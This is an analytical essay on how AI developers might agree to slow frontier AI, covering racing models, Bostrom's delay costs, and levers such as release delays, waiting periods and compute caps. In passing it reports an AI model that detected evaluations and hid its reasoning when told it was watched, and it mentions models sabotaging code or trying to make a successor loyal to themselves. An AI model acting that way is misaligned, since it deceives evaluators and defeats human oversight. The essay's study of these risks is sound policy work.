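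In the United States, the outsider in these arguments is usually China. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports that President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but he thinks American companies are far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. thezvi puts the lead higher than Amodei does, and thinks the United States could manage competition from China if that were the only objection to a pause.

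The model oversimplifies by treating h as constant. A developer with a six-month lead is much less likely to be overtaken in the first month of a delay than in the sixth. Competition from China is therefore a weak reason for an American company to reject a six-week delay, but a strong reason not to wait many years alone. Other American companies are closer behind, so the risk of being overtaken by them rises sooner.

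Policy can also change h. Lifland thinks the necessary slowdown is far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

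Amodei would rather hold China back. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and protecting models better against theft. He also wants measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's stronger one. Lifland would take similar measures if negotiations failed, so the two disagree less about China's intentions than about what to try first.

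### What delay costs people alive now

Bostrom's paper contains the most detailed argument that delay is very harmful. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He counts only the interests of people already alive.

He first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without it, and that with it everyone would permanently have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching lengthens the average life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

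He then asks when to launch. His simplest timing model is close to the inequality above, with no outsider and no lower limit on the risk. His cost of delay is mainly a death rate of 2.5% a year, or about 0.2% a month, which is the value of d in the illustration. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays as the best ones for people alive today:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
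|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays are mostly justified when safety work moves at a moderate speed. If it is very fast, the wait is soon over, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, unless the starting risk is very high. Launching at the best time may still be extremely dangerous. By Bostrom's formula, if the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch comes when the chance of killing everyone is still about 19%.

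The results also depend on how people value the years they might gain. For a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay was 8.1 months. If people discount future years at 3% annually, it becomes 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, there should be no delay. If people are moderately averse to gambling with their lives as well, the best delay is 1.1 years. Two partners who agree on every fact could therefore differ by more than two years on the best delay, and further safety research would not resolve that disagreement.

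People's stakes differ too. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. He adds that an old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds Bostrom's paper alarming. He objects that it leaves out future generations, whose interests were central to Bostrom's earlier work, and that it considers people's well-being but not their other preferences. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He also points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

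Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves out future generations and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for the conclusions. The omission matters a great deal because, if future people count, a few years of delay are a very small loss compared with a permanent one. Bostrom himself notes, in reviewing earlier work, that very long delays can then be best. The objection about consent doesn't depend on the numbers, because even a correct calculation of average life expectancy would not give two companies the right to take the risk on everybody's behalf.

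McAleese notes that delaying superintelligence could also increase other existential risks, such as those from synthetic biology, because superintelligence could reduce most of them. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 post by Binder, makes a similar comparison for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and calculated that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

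When partners weigh the downside of a delay, they should count only the benefits that the delayed step would add. Nadella's two aims, pacing frontier development and spreading AI's benefits faster, are therefore compatible, because existing models can reach more people while developers hold back the next one.

### Questions that separate the disagreements

The most useful question is "would you wait if every rival waited too?" Thezvi, following the blogger Scott Alexander, wants Amodei to answer it. Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes people can build it safely. If every rival waited, only the first reason would no longer apply, and thezvi presumes that Amodei would still say no.

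A partner who answers yes is worried about outsiders, so the coalition should look for an agreement with them and a way to check it. No such agreement will persuade a partner who answers no, and the coalition should then discuss whether safety work is effective and what would be lost by delaying. The question should state a length of time, because otherwise two people with identical views could give opposite answers. With Alder's figures, for example, the answer is yes for a year and no for five years.

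Other questions help to narrow down the rest:

| Question | What to learn from the answer |
|---|---|
| How dangerous is the step today, and how safe could it become? | Whether the partners disagree about the danger itself |
| What would you do with three more months? | Whether there is safety work ready to use the time |
| What can we learn only by taking the step, and would a smaller step teach it? | Whether they can divide the step |
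| What would keep improving while we waited? | Whether to expect an overhang |
| If the rival were as careful as we are, would you mind if it went first? | Whether the concern is danger or competitive position |
| Would you choose differently if future generations did not count? | Whether they disagree about values |

Partners should answer separately, in writing, and with rough numbers where they can. Each can then replace its own numbers with the other's, one at a time, and see whether its decision changes. If only one replacement changes it, they know what to investigate. If none does, the disagreement may come from a combination of smaller differences, or from something nobody has written down.

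Answers can be insincere. A partner that expects the others never to wait loses nothing by promising to wait if everyone else does. So it helps to ask what the partner is doing to get everyone to wait.

Bostrom fears that people could keep putting off superintelligence, deciding "not today" each time the date comes round, like a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. So a partner who keeps asking for one more month should also have to say what would persuade it to go ahead. If nothing would, the dispute is about whether to take the step at all.

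## Why partners with the same aim still race

Suppose Alder and Birch answer all these questions the same way. Both think the new model is dangerous without a working monitor, and both would gladly wait for one. But suppose they have stopped working together and each has its own version of the model. Each may still start using its version early, because it expects the other to do so and does not want to come second.

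### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams give up when they compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

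A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, they do not care who succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the second team needs a safety level just below s − Δ, which is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects s(1 − e). It therefore prefers to overtake when

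s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being worth overtaking. Its safety level is therefore

s = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e

This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues state without derivation. Less safe outcomes can also be stable, but only if the second team is willing to win at a safety level so low that it would rather have lost.

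With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity falls to 0.2, safety rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. But if the lead then shrinks to 0.02, safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

The teams in the last case are fairly friendly, as each values the other's success at 80% of its own. They still cut safety because they are nearly tied. If the leader took every precaution, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.98. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.98, compared with 0.8 if it lost. The leader would have to cut its own safety to stay ahead, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the leader's safety level fell to 0.1. At that point the expected payoffs are 0.1 for the leader and 0.08 for the second team, compared with 1 and 0.8 under full safety.

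### More information and more teams

One might expect teams to behave more safely if they knew where their rivals stood. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
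| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows its rival is just ahead can judge whether a small cut in safety would win the race. Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, cannot judge this, and in this model that is always the safest case. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the conditions. Knowing everyone's is safer when enmity between teams is low and capability matters little.

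More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capabilities differ widely. Then only weak teams take risks, and with more teams a weak one is less likely to win. The benefit can be small. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread between 0 and 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. A more recent model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), supports the usual pattern. In that model, splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

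The finding about information is less robust. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that states that learn about each other may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and cut safety drastically. In their model, public information is safer than private information unless the race is very decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. Armstrong and colleagues assume the most decisive race possible, in which the highest score always wins.

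Their model has other limits, several of which they acknowledge. It assumes that every pair of teams has the same enmity, that teams choose their safety level once instead of adjusting it during the race, and that nobody can wait for the technology to become safer. It also assumes a single prize, but Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that AI development may have no finish line. Companies would then race to stay ahead, and coming second once would matter less. The percentages above are therefore no guide to the real risk. The model is more useful for explaining why goodwill alone may not stop two close competitors from cutting safety.

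### The partner that has fallen behind

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race in which competitors can wait. Two states gradually learn about a risky technology. At each point, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or hold off. A disaster harms each state more than losing the race would.

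In this model, a larger gap can be more dangerous than a small one. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is too far behind to have much chance of winning, it waits unless it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the trailing state has a reasonable chance, it gambles on technology it barely understands. The leader may then take more risk too, to end the race before its rival causes a disaster. In such a race, the danger falls if the trailing state catches up, because it can then achieve the same performance more safely.

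There is some experimental evidence that falling behind drives competitors towards unsafe development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The player who was further ahead at the end won a large prize, but a winner also risked a setback. The experiment is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, since a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

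Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In one example with fairly low enmity, neither state uses the most powerful version when each use has more than about a 20% chance of disaster, though they may still use a weaker version. Below about 17%, both use the most powerful version at every stage. Lowering the chance of disaster per use from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further safety improvements reduce the total risk, because the states are already using the technology as fully as they can.

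A half-repaired monitor could create this problem for Alder and Birch. If it caught enough violations to make both companies comfortable using their models, but still missed dangerous ones, they might have been safer with a monitor that neither trusted. Partners who share partial safety results should therefore ask what the others will do with them. Lower enmity, by contrast, either reduces the risk or leaves it unchanged, both in this model and in that of Armstrong and colleagues.

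### When trust is enough

People often call an AI race a prisoner's dilemma, which is a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. It may instead be an assurance game, in which each side wants to wait if it is confident that the others will. The payoffs below, invented for illustration, describe an assurance game:

| A partner's choice | The others all wait | At least one other races |
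|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | −4 |
| Race | 6 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that the others all wait. Waiting is worth 10p − 4(1 − p), and racing is worth 6p, so waiting is better when p is more than one half. Everyone waiting and everyone racing are both stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to switch.

If racing while the others wait yields 12 points instead of 6, the partners face a prisoner's dilemma. Each partner always does better by racing, even if it is certain the others will wait. As trust rises from none to complete, the advantage of racing falls only from 4 points to 2.

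The number of partners matters even in the assurance game. A company with one rival that is 80% likely to wait should wait too. If it has four such rivals that decide independently, the chance that all of them wait is only 41%, so it should race. Waiting would be the better choice only if each of the four were at least 84% likely to wait.

Public statements are weak evidence of which game AI developers are playing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote two remarks from January 2026. Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh read this as a wish to slow down if rivals do. But someone in a prisoner's dilemma could honestly say the same, since in both games each player gets 10 if everyone waits and 0 if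 everyone races. A better test is whether a developer would stop if it knew that all its rivals had stopped and that nobody would notice if it carried on.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the prisoner's dilemma view of competition between countries. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate how much racing raises the risk of catastrophe and provokes rivals to race. If this is right, the payoff from racing while others hold back is lower than it seems, and some countries wrongly think they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

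Whether partners race depends partly on how much more the winner gets than the loser. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, and a country that races accepts a safety level of 0.85. If that level is the country's chance of avoiding a disaster, and a disaster is worth nothing, then racing is worth at most 0.85 even to a country certain to win. Two evenly matched countries that both wait can each expect 1 − W/2, which is more than 0.85 if W is below 0.3. So a country that expects its rival to wait should also wait if losing is not much worse than winning, but racing may be the better choice if the winner takes nearly everything.

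OpenAI's pause in September 2026 does not fit either game easily. In both, a partner that expects others to race should race too, but OpenAI stopped without knowing what standards its rivals were following. One explanation is that it thought the danger of continuing was worse than falling behind. A developer that believes this should wait whatever the others do, at least until its own model is safe enough to use.

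### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues, who were all at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. One is trust, meaning confidence that the others will cooperate. The other four each concern one of the payoffs in the table above. Changing any of them by two points lowers the level of trust that a partner needs before it waits:

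| Condition | What it means here | Change in payoff | Waiting pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The others will probably wait | None | 50% |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains more if all wait | 10 to 12 | 40% |
| Low exposure | Waiting alone costs less | −4 to −2 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Racing alone gains less | 6 to 4 | 40% |
| Shared downside | Everyone loses more if all race | 0 to −2 | 33% |

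With these payoffs, lowering exposure and increasing the shared downside help most, though this would not hold for every set of payoffs. Both matter to a partner that fears the others will race. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoff for racing alone is 12, the same two-point changes achieve nothing. The partners first have to make the payoff for racing alone lower than the payoff when everyone waits, by increasing the shared upside or reducing the advantage. Close competition tends to make this harder, because each company then has more to gain by racing while the others wait.

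When one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it in return. Distrust spreads in the same way, so a single mistake or misunderstanding could end cooperation. Askell and colleagues therefore see some value in forgiveness. They also warn that treating companies as if they care only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

Cooperation is generally easier when the same companies meet repeatedly. A company that races now may lose the others' cooperation later, which can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to an assurance game. This incentive to cooperate is weaker if AI progress is very rapid, because a company that expects one step to put it permanently ahead has little reason to worry about how its rivals will treat it afterwards.

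Companies can also invest more or less in safety, rather than simply waiting or racing. They may neglect it without meaning to, and they can disagree about whether someone has broken an agreement. As a result, two partners could each believe that they were waiting and the other was racing.

### Promises that will not be worth keeping

Partners face a commitment problem when they would all gain from an agreement, but at least one will later have a reason to break it and cannot convincingly promise not to. The political scientist James Fearon made this one of his main explanations for war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is destructive, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. But a state that is growing stronger may be unable to convince its weakening rival that it will not demand more once it has the power. The rival may therefore attack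 now, even if a believable promise would have left both better off.

Suppose Alder is six months ahead of Birch, and they consider an agreement that neither will use its new model until the monitor works. The agreement would not cover research into better algorithms, so Birch would catch up during the wait. It would then have much more to gain by breaking the agreement than it had at the start. Even if Alder knows that Birch is sincere today, it may refuse to sign because it can predict what Birch's investors and managers will want in six months.

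This problem differs from ordinary mistrust and needs a different remedy. In the assurance game, partners only have to believe each other's promises, because each already wants to wait if it expects the others to wait. In the prisoner's dilemma, they also need a way to enforce those promises, such as a penalty. The game can change while an agreement is in force. If the gain from racing alone rises from 6 to 12 as a valuable capability comes within reach, partners who needed only reassurance may need enforcement within months.

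### When each side can respond

Unlike *Racing to the Precipice*, two economics papers from 2026 let rivals see what each other does and react. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a steady speed. Once the more capable model gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

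The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum speed of AI development, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster, then falls into one of three ranges:

| Danger of racing | Example with g = ½, α = 2, β = 1 | What can last |
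|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

In the lowest range, either firm would gain by abandoning a joint slowdown, even though its rival would notice. The middle range resembles the assurance game, in which both firms do better if both keep pace with safety research, but neither can bring this about alone. In one example, a leader that slows down and finds its rival still racing gets about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. This loss is small, but it is enough to deter a firm that cares only about profit from slowing down. In the highest range, racing is so dangerous that a firm would sometimes slow down even against a rival that never does.

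Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that advance only as fast as the research give up less growth. Fudenberg and Koh consider steady progress in safety, which lets cautious firms move faster. Stafford and colleagues find that safety improvements can backfire, but their case is a one-off improvement that tempts states to use a more dangerous technology.

Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that sees only its rival's released AI models will not notice at first if the rival starts racing. When safety research moves at half the maximum speed, a firm that races unseen for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. If danger is in the middle range and stays below the upper limit however far capability runs ahead, pacing can last only if racing is detected soon enough. The model therefore supports letting outside evaluators see internal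 progress, which contradicts the older finding that teams are safest when they know least. The results differ because teams in the older model cannot respond to what they learn by slowing down together.

However, learning sooner whether a rival has stopped can undermine an agreement to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is very low, both firms race until disaster strikes, even if both would have been willing to stop. With somewhat more trust, they can stop together at an agreed time. But if each firm will soon learn whether the other has stopped, it is tempted to keep going until it knows, and the agreement fails.

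In one of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. Stopping together works if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, but fails if it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units. Below 0.6, news travels fast enough that a firm benefits from stopping first and letting the rival follow. Such low trust is enough only because the example assumes extreme danger, with a 63% chance of disaster in each unit of time that the race continues.

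Both papers assume two firms that know how dangerous racing is and care only about their own profits. Real developers disagree about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on its models' progress in perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, although it considered the figures competitively sensitive. A rival that learns from the figures that it is nearly level with OpenAI might cut back on safety to get ahead, as *Racing to the Precipice* predicts. If later figures show OpenAI slowing down, the rival might instead be reassured. But the figures can reassure rivals only if rivals trust them and OpenAI includes its internal models soon after training them.

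## Choosing which step to hold back

Even if Alder and Birch trust each other enough to agree on a delay, they still have to decide which step to delay, and that choice can matter more than the delay's length. By Lifland's figures, waiting two weeks before using each new model for AI research would slow dangerous AI more than postponing one training run by six weeks.

### Release

Holding back a release protects the public from people who would misuse the model, and gives the developer time to test it and improve its filters. But it does not protect anyone from a model that escapes control inside the company. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that holding back a release also does not slow the growth of capabilities, since the developer can keep training stronger models and using them itself.

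Delaying a release hurts a developer mostly commercially. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that every week of waiting gives rivals a chance to release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A developer can recover some of this loss by improving the model while it waits.

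A delay for testing is only as useful as the tests. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI's Astra model, released in September 2026, detected about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told it that someone was reading its reasoning, it wrote down much less of that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A few more weeks of the same tests would probably not have given them an answer.

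If American developers delay releases, they may lose less of their lead over China than one would expect. Chinese developers train on the outputs of released American models and copy techniques that have already worked. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help, though the evidence for these numbers is thin. If American developers held every model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have older models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. American developers have begun to hide their models' full reasoning, which Anthropic says has cut the data that copiers can collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, a release delay would prevent less copying, but Anthropic expects copiers to find ways around it.

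### The start of a training run

Nobody can steal or misuse a model that does not exist yet, so postponing a training run is the safest of these delays as far as that one model is concerned. It also leaves more time for alignment work.

Anthropic has delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, until January 2027, and is using the time to move staff to safety work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), it also now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters of computers and is gradually replacing other companies' software components with its own. OpenAI similarly paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 to tighten security and run more tests.

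Lotz reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are so close together. Lifland thinks it matters much less. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Both could be right, because a company can fall six weeks behind with its next product while the research that leads to dangerous models continues almost as before.

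Amodei admits that Anthropic's continuing smaller experiments will make up for some of the delay, but far from all of it. The company can presumably use the computers meant for the training run for other research in the meantime. When the run starts, Anthropic can use any better methods found since November. The main benefit of the six-week delay therefore has to come from the safety work done during it. If the weights are no harder to steal in January than they were in November, the delay will have achieved very little.

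### Use inside the company

Alder and Birch disagree about internal use. Delaying this step addresses the harm a model could do from inside the company that developed it, such as sabotaging code or using the company's computers to attack somebody else's. The delay gives the developer time to repair its monitoring before the model has access to anything important.

How much a company loses by holding back a new model depends on how much it relies on its models. Anthropic has about 30,000 AI agents working on research and engineering, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. If it held back a new model, those agents could keep running on the old one. The company would lose only the new model's advantage over the old one, which may be small for routine work and large for research.

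Anthropic has postponed the "full" internal deployment of one model, which could mean that some teams already have it. If those teams build the next model, the delay does not restrict the people whose use matters most. Partners who agree to delay internal use should therefore specify which teams and tasks the delay covers. It probably should not cover all of them, since safety researchers need access to the model to study it.

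### Use in AI research

A waiting period specifically delays internal use that could lead to full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that such self-improvement might make humans more likely to lose control of AI. Anthropic is experimenting with a waiting period of 14 days for each model that "advances the frontier", with an exemption for safety work. Amodei proposes that the law start with 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend this substantially.

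Besides giving people time to test each model, a waiting period slows the process down by more than the length of a single wait.

To see why, suppose that each new model makes research twice as fast as the last. Without a waiting period, the first four models take 8, 4, 2 and 1 months to build. With a two-month waiting period, researchers spend the first two months after each new model working with its predecessor at half the speed, so they lose a month's progress each time. The second model arrives one month late, the third two months and the fourth three. The total delay grows with every generation, whereas postponing a single training run adds a delay only once.

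Lifland gives these median estimates:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The delay to the first milestone is roughly one waiting period, and the delay to the second is nearly two.

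The estimates come from the AI Futures Model, which simulates how quickly a developer improves its algorithms. Progress depends on computing power for experiments, the labour of the people and AI agents who write the code, and skill at choosing which experiments to run. Better models add labour and skill, which speeds up the search for further improvements, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. A waiting period forces the developer to do this research with older models.

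For the 60 to 90 day wait, the model assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could improve its models in many small steps and argue that none was significant. It could also start the clock on an early version of a model and upgrade it during the wait. The exemption for safety work is another weak point. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself where safety work ends and capabilities work begins.

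Lifland stresses that his figures are medians of wide distributions. Revisions to the model are another reason not to rely on them too heavily. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), improvements since April 2025 had moved the model's median date for the full automation of coding by three to five years. Most of that shift came from changes in how the model represents the automation of AI research, which is what a waiting period acts on. I trust the model's ranking of the three delays much more than its estimates in weeks.

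Experts also disagree about how much AI speeds up its own development. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic, but outsiders cannot check the data. Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, which is lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate but still high.

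If the loop is weak, a waiting period has little effect. If each model in the example made research only 10% faster, instead of twice as fast, the two-month wait would delay the fourth model by about 17 days instead of three months. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself can accept a wait that they expect to cause almost no delay. Partners may therefore be able to agree on a waiting period without first agreeing on how strong the loop is. Agreement would be harder if only one of them had to wait, because a developer that expects rapid self-improvement would expect waiting alone to put it far behind.

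### Total research computing power

A research and development (R and D) compute cap limits the total computing power that a developer may use for experiments, AI agents that help with research, and training new models. A developer cannot get around the cap by moving work from one of these to another, as it can when an agreement postpones only a training run. The cap addresses the general danger that capabilities will advance faster than people can make them safe.

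In its August 2026 proposals, the AI Futures Project limits capability work by setting minimum shares of computing power for other uses. For example, a developer would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for improving capabilities. Requiring 100% for outside customers would amount to a pause.

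Anthropic recently spent about 6% of its R&D computing power on safety work, according to Reporter.gr. Under the proposal, safety would get 25 of the 30 points left after serving customers, or 83%. That would be a drastic change, even though the developer could keep selling its existing models.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, also describes pacing as moving resources to other uses. Under its proposal, policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. Developers that passed a threshold would then have an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work, such as new applications of existing AI.

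*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on total R&D computing power, along with a tax that rises as a developer approaches the cap. The cap is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misalignment, and the tax is for those that grow gradually, such as social changes that people need time to adapt to. A separate limit on the size of individual training runs would make evasion harder.

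Developers could still make up lost time by generating large amounts of training data before the cap took effect. They could also have a customer produce data with their models and then buy it back, so that computing power used for research looked like computing power sold to customers. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customers' data.

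*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much AI progress would slow if computing power grew more slowly, which is a milder restriction than a cap. It measures progress by time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they take a person. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If the horizon would otherwise double every four months, it would double every eight, and after a year it would be 2.8 times as long as at the start instead of 8 times. The model assumes that researchers need more computing power for experiments to find better algorithms. If they could find them with hardly any more, progress would slow less.

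A severe cap in one country could use up its lead. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. It argues that the Americans could give up a large share and lose less ground than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. But the AI Futures Project's example would leave them 5% of their computing power for capabilities research, about 0.8 times what Chinese developers have for all purposes. American developers would still start with better models and algorithms. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up even if the United States stopped completely.

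### Caps compared with waiting periods

The AI Futures Project compared its compute shares with its nine-month minimum age for models used in AI research. The age rule allowed faster progress while models were still fairly weak, and slowed it more once they were strong. The example from earlier shows why. The table gives the month in which each model arrives, and the cap cuts research speed by a sixth, a figure chosen so that both restrictions delay the fourth model equally:

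| Model | No restriction | Two-month waiting period | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 | 9.6 |
| Second | 12 | 13 | 14.4 |
| Third | 14 | 16 | 16.8 |
| Fourth | 15 | 18 | 18 |

More than half of the cap's three-month delay comes before the first model exists. The waiting period adds no delay then, but it lengthens the time between the third and fourth models from one month to two. The cap adds only about six days to that interval.

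Time is probably more valuable late in the process, when models are more dangerous and can also help more with safety research. This favours waiting periods. But a rule about how a model is used requires someone to judge what counts as AI research, whereas a cap mostly requires counting. A cap also works if AI does little to speed up AI research and progress comes mainly from people and experiments.

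The AI Futures Project recommended in August that governments choose either a waiting period or a cap. In a December post, Lifland supports both a longer waiting period and caps, and prefers caps to Amodei's idea of blocking models that pass capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Partners who mainly fear runaway self-improvement should probably start with a waiting period, since it does little harm if they turn out to be wrong. If they think AI is already advancing too fast for safety research, they need a cap.

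### Objections to caps

A cap limits what a developer spends, regardless of how safe its models are. A developer that catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself should withdraw the model, but a cap does not require that. A cap could also discourage safer designs, because some need much more computing power for the same ability. The AI Futures Project accepts that caps are an imperfect substitute for limiting risk directly, but values them because they apply equally to every developer and would be hard for a government to use against a company it disliked.

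Better algorithms also weaken a cap. The think tank CNAS (2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving every eight or nine months. At eight months, a fixed limit on the size of training runs would, after two years, allow models that would originally have needed eight times as much computing power. An R&D cap is less exposed to this because it also restricts the experiments that lead to better algorithms, but people can still have ideas, and developers outside the cap can publish theirs. If the cap is a percentage of a developer's computing power, a developer that triples its computing power can triple its research without exceeding the cap, so the partners may prefer an absolute limit.

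Safety research also needs computing power, for experiments and for running monitors. A cap that didn't exempt it could slow safety and capabilities equally, and the partners would gain time without being able to use it well. But if safety work is exempt, developers have a reason to label other research as safety, and much research serves both purposes. This is why the AI Futures Project wants developers to publish the exempt work. A company that used its safety share to improve capabilities would pay for all of the research and have to share the results with its competitors.

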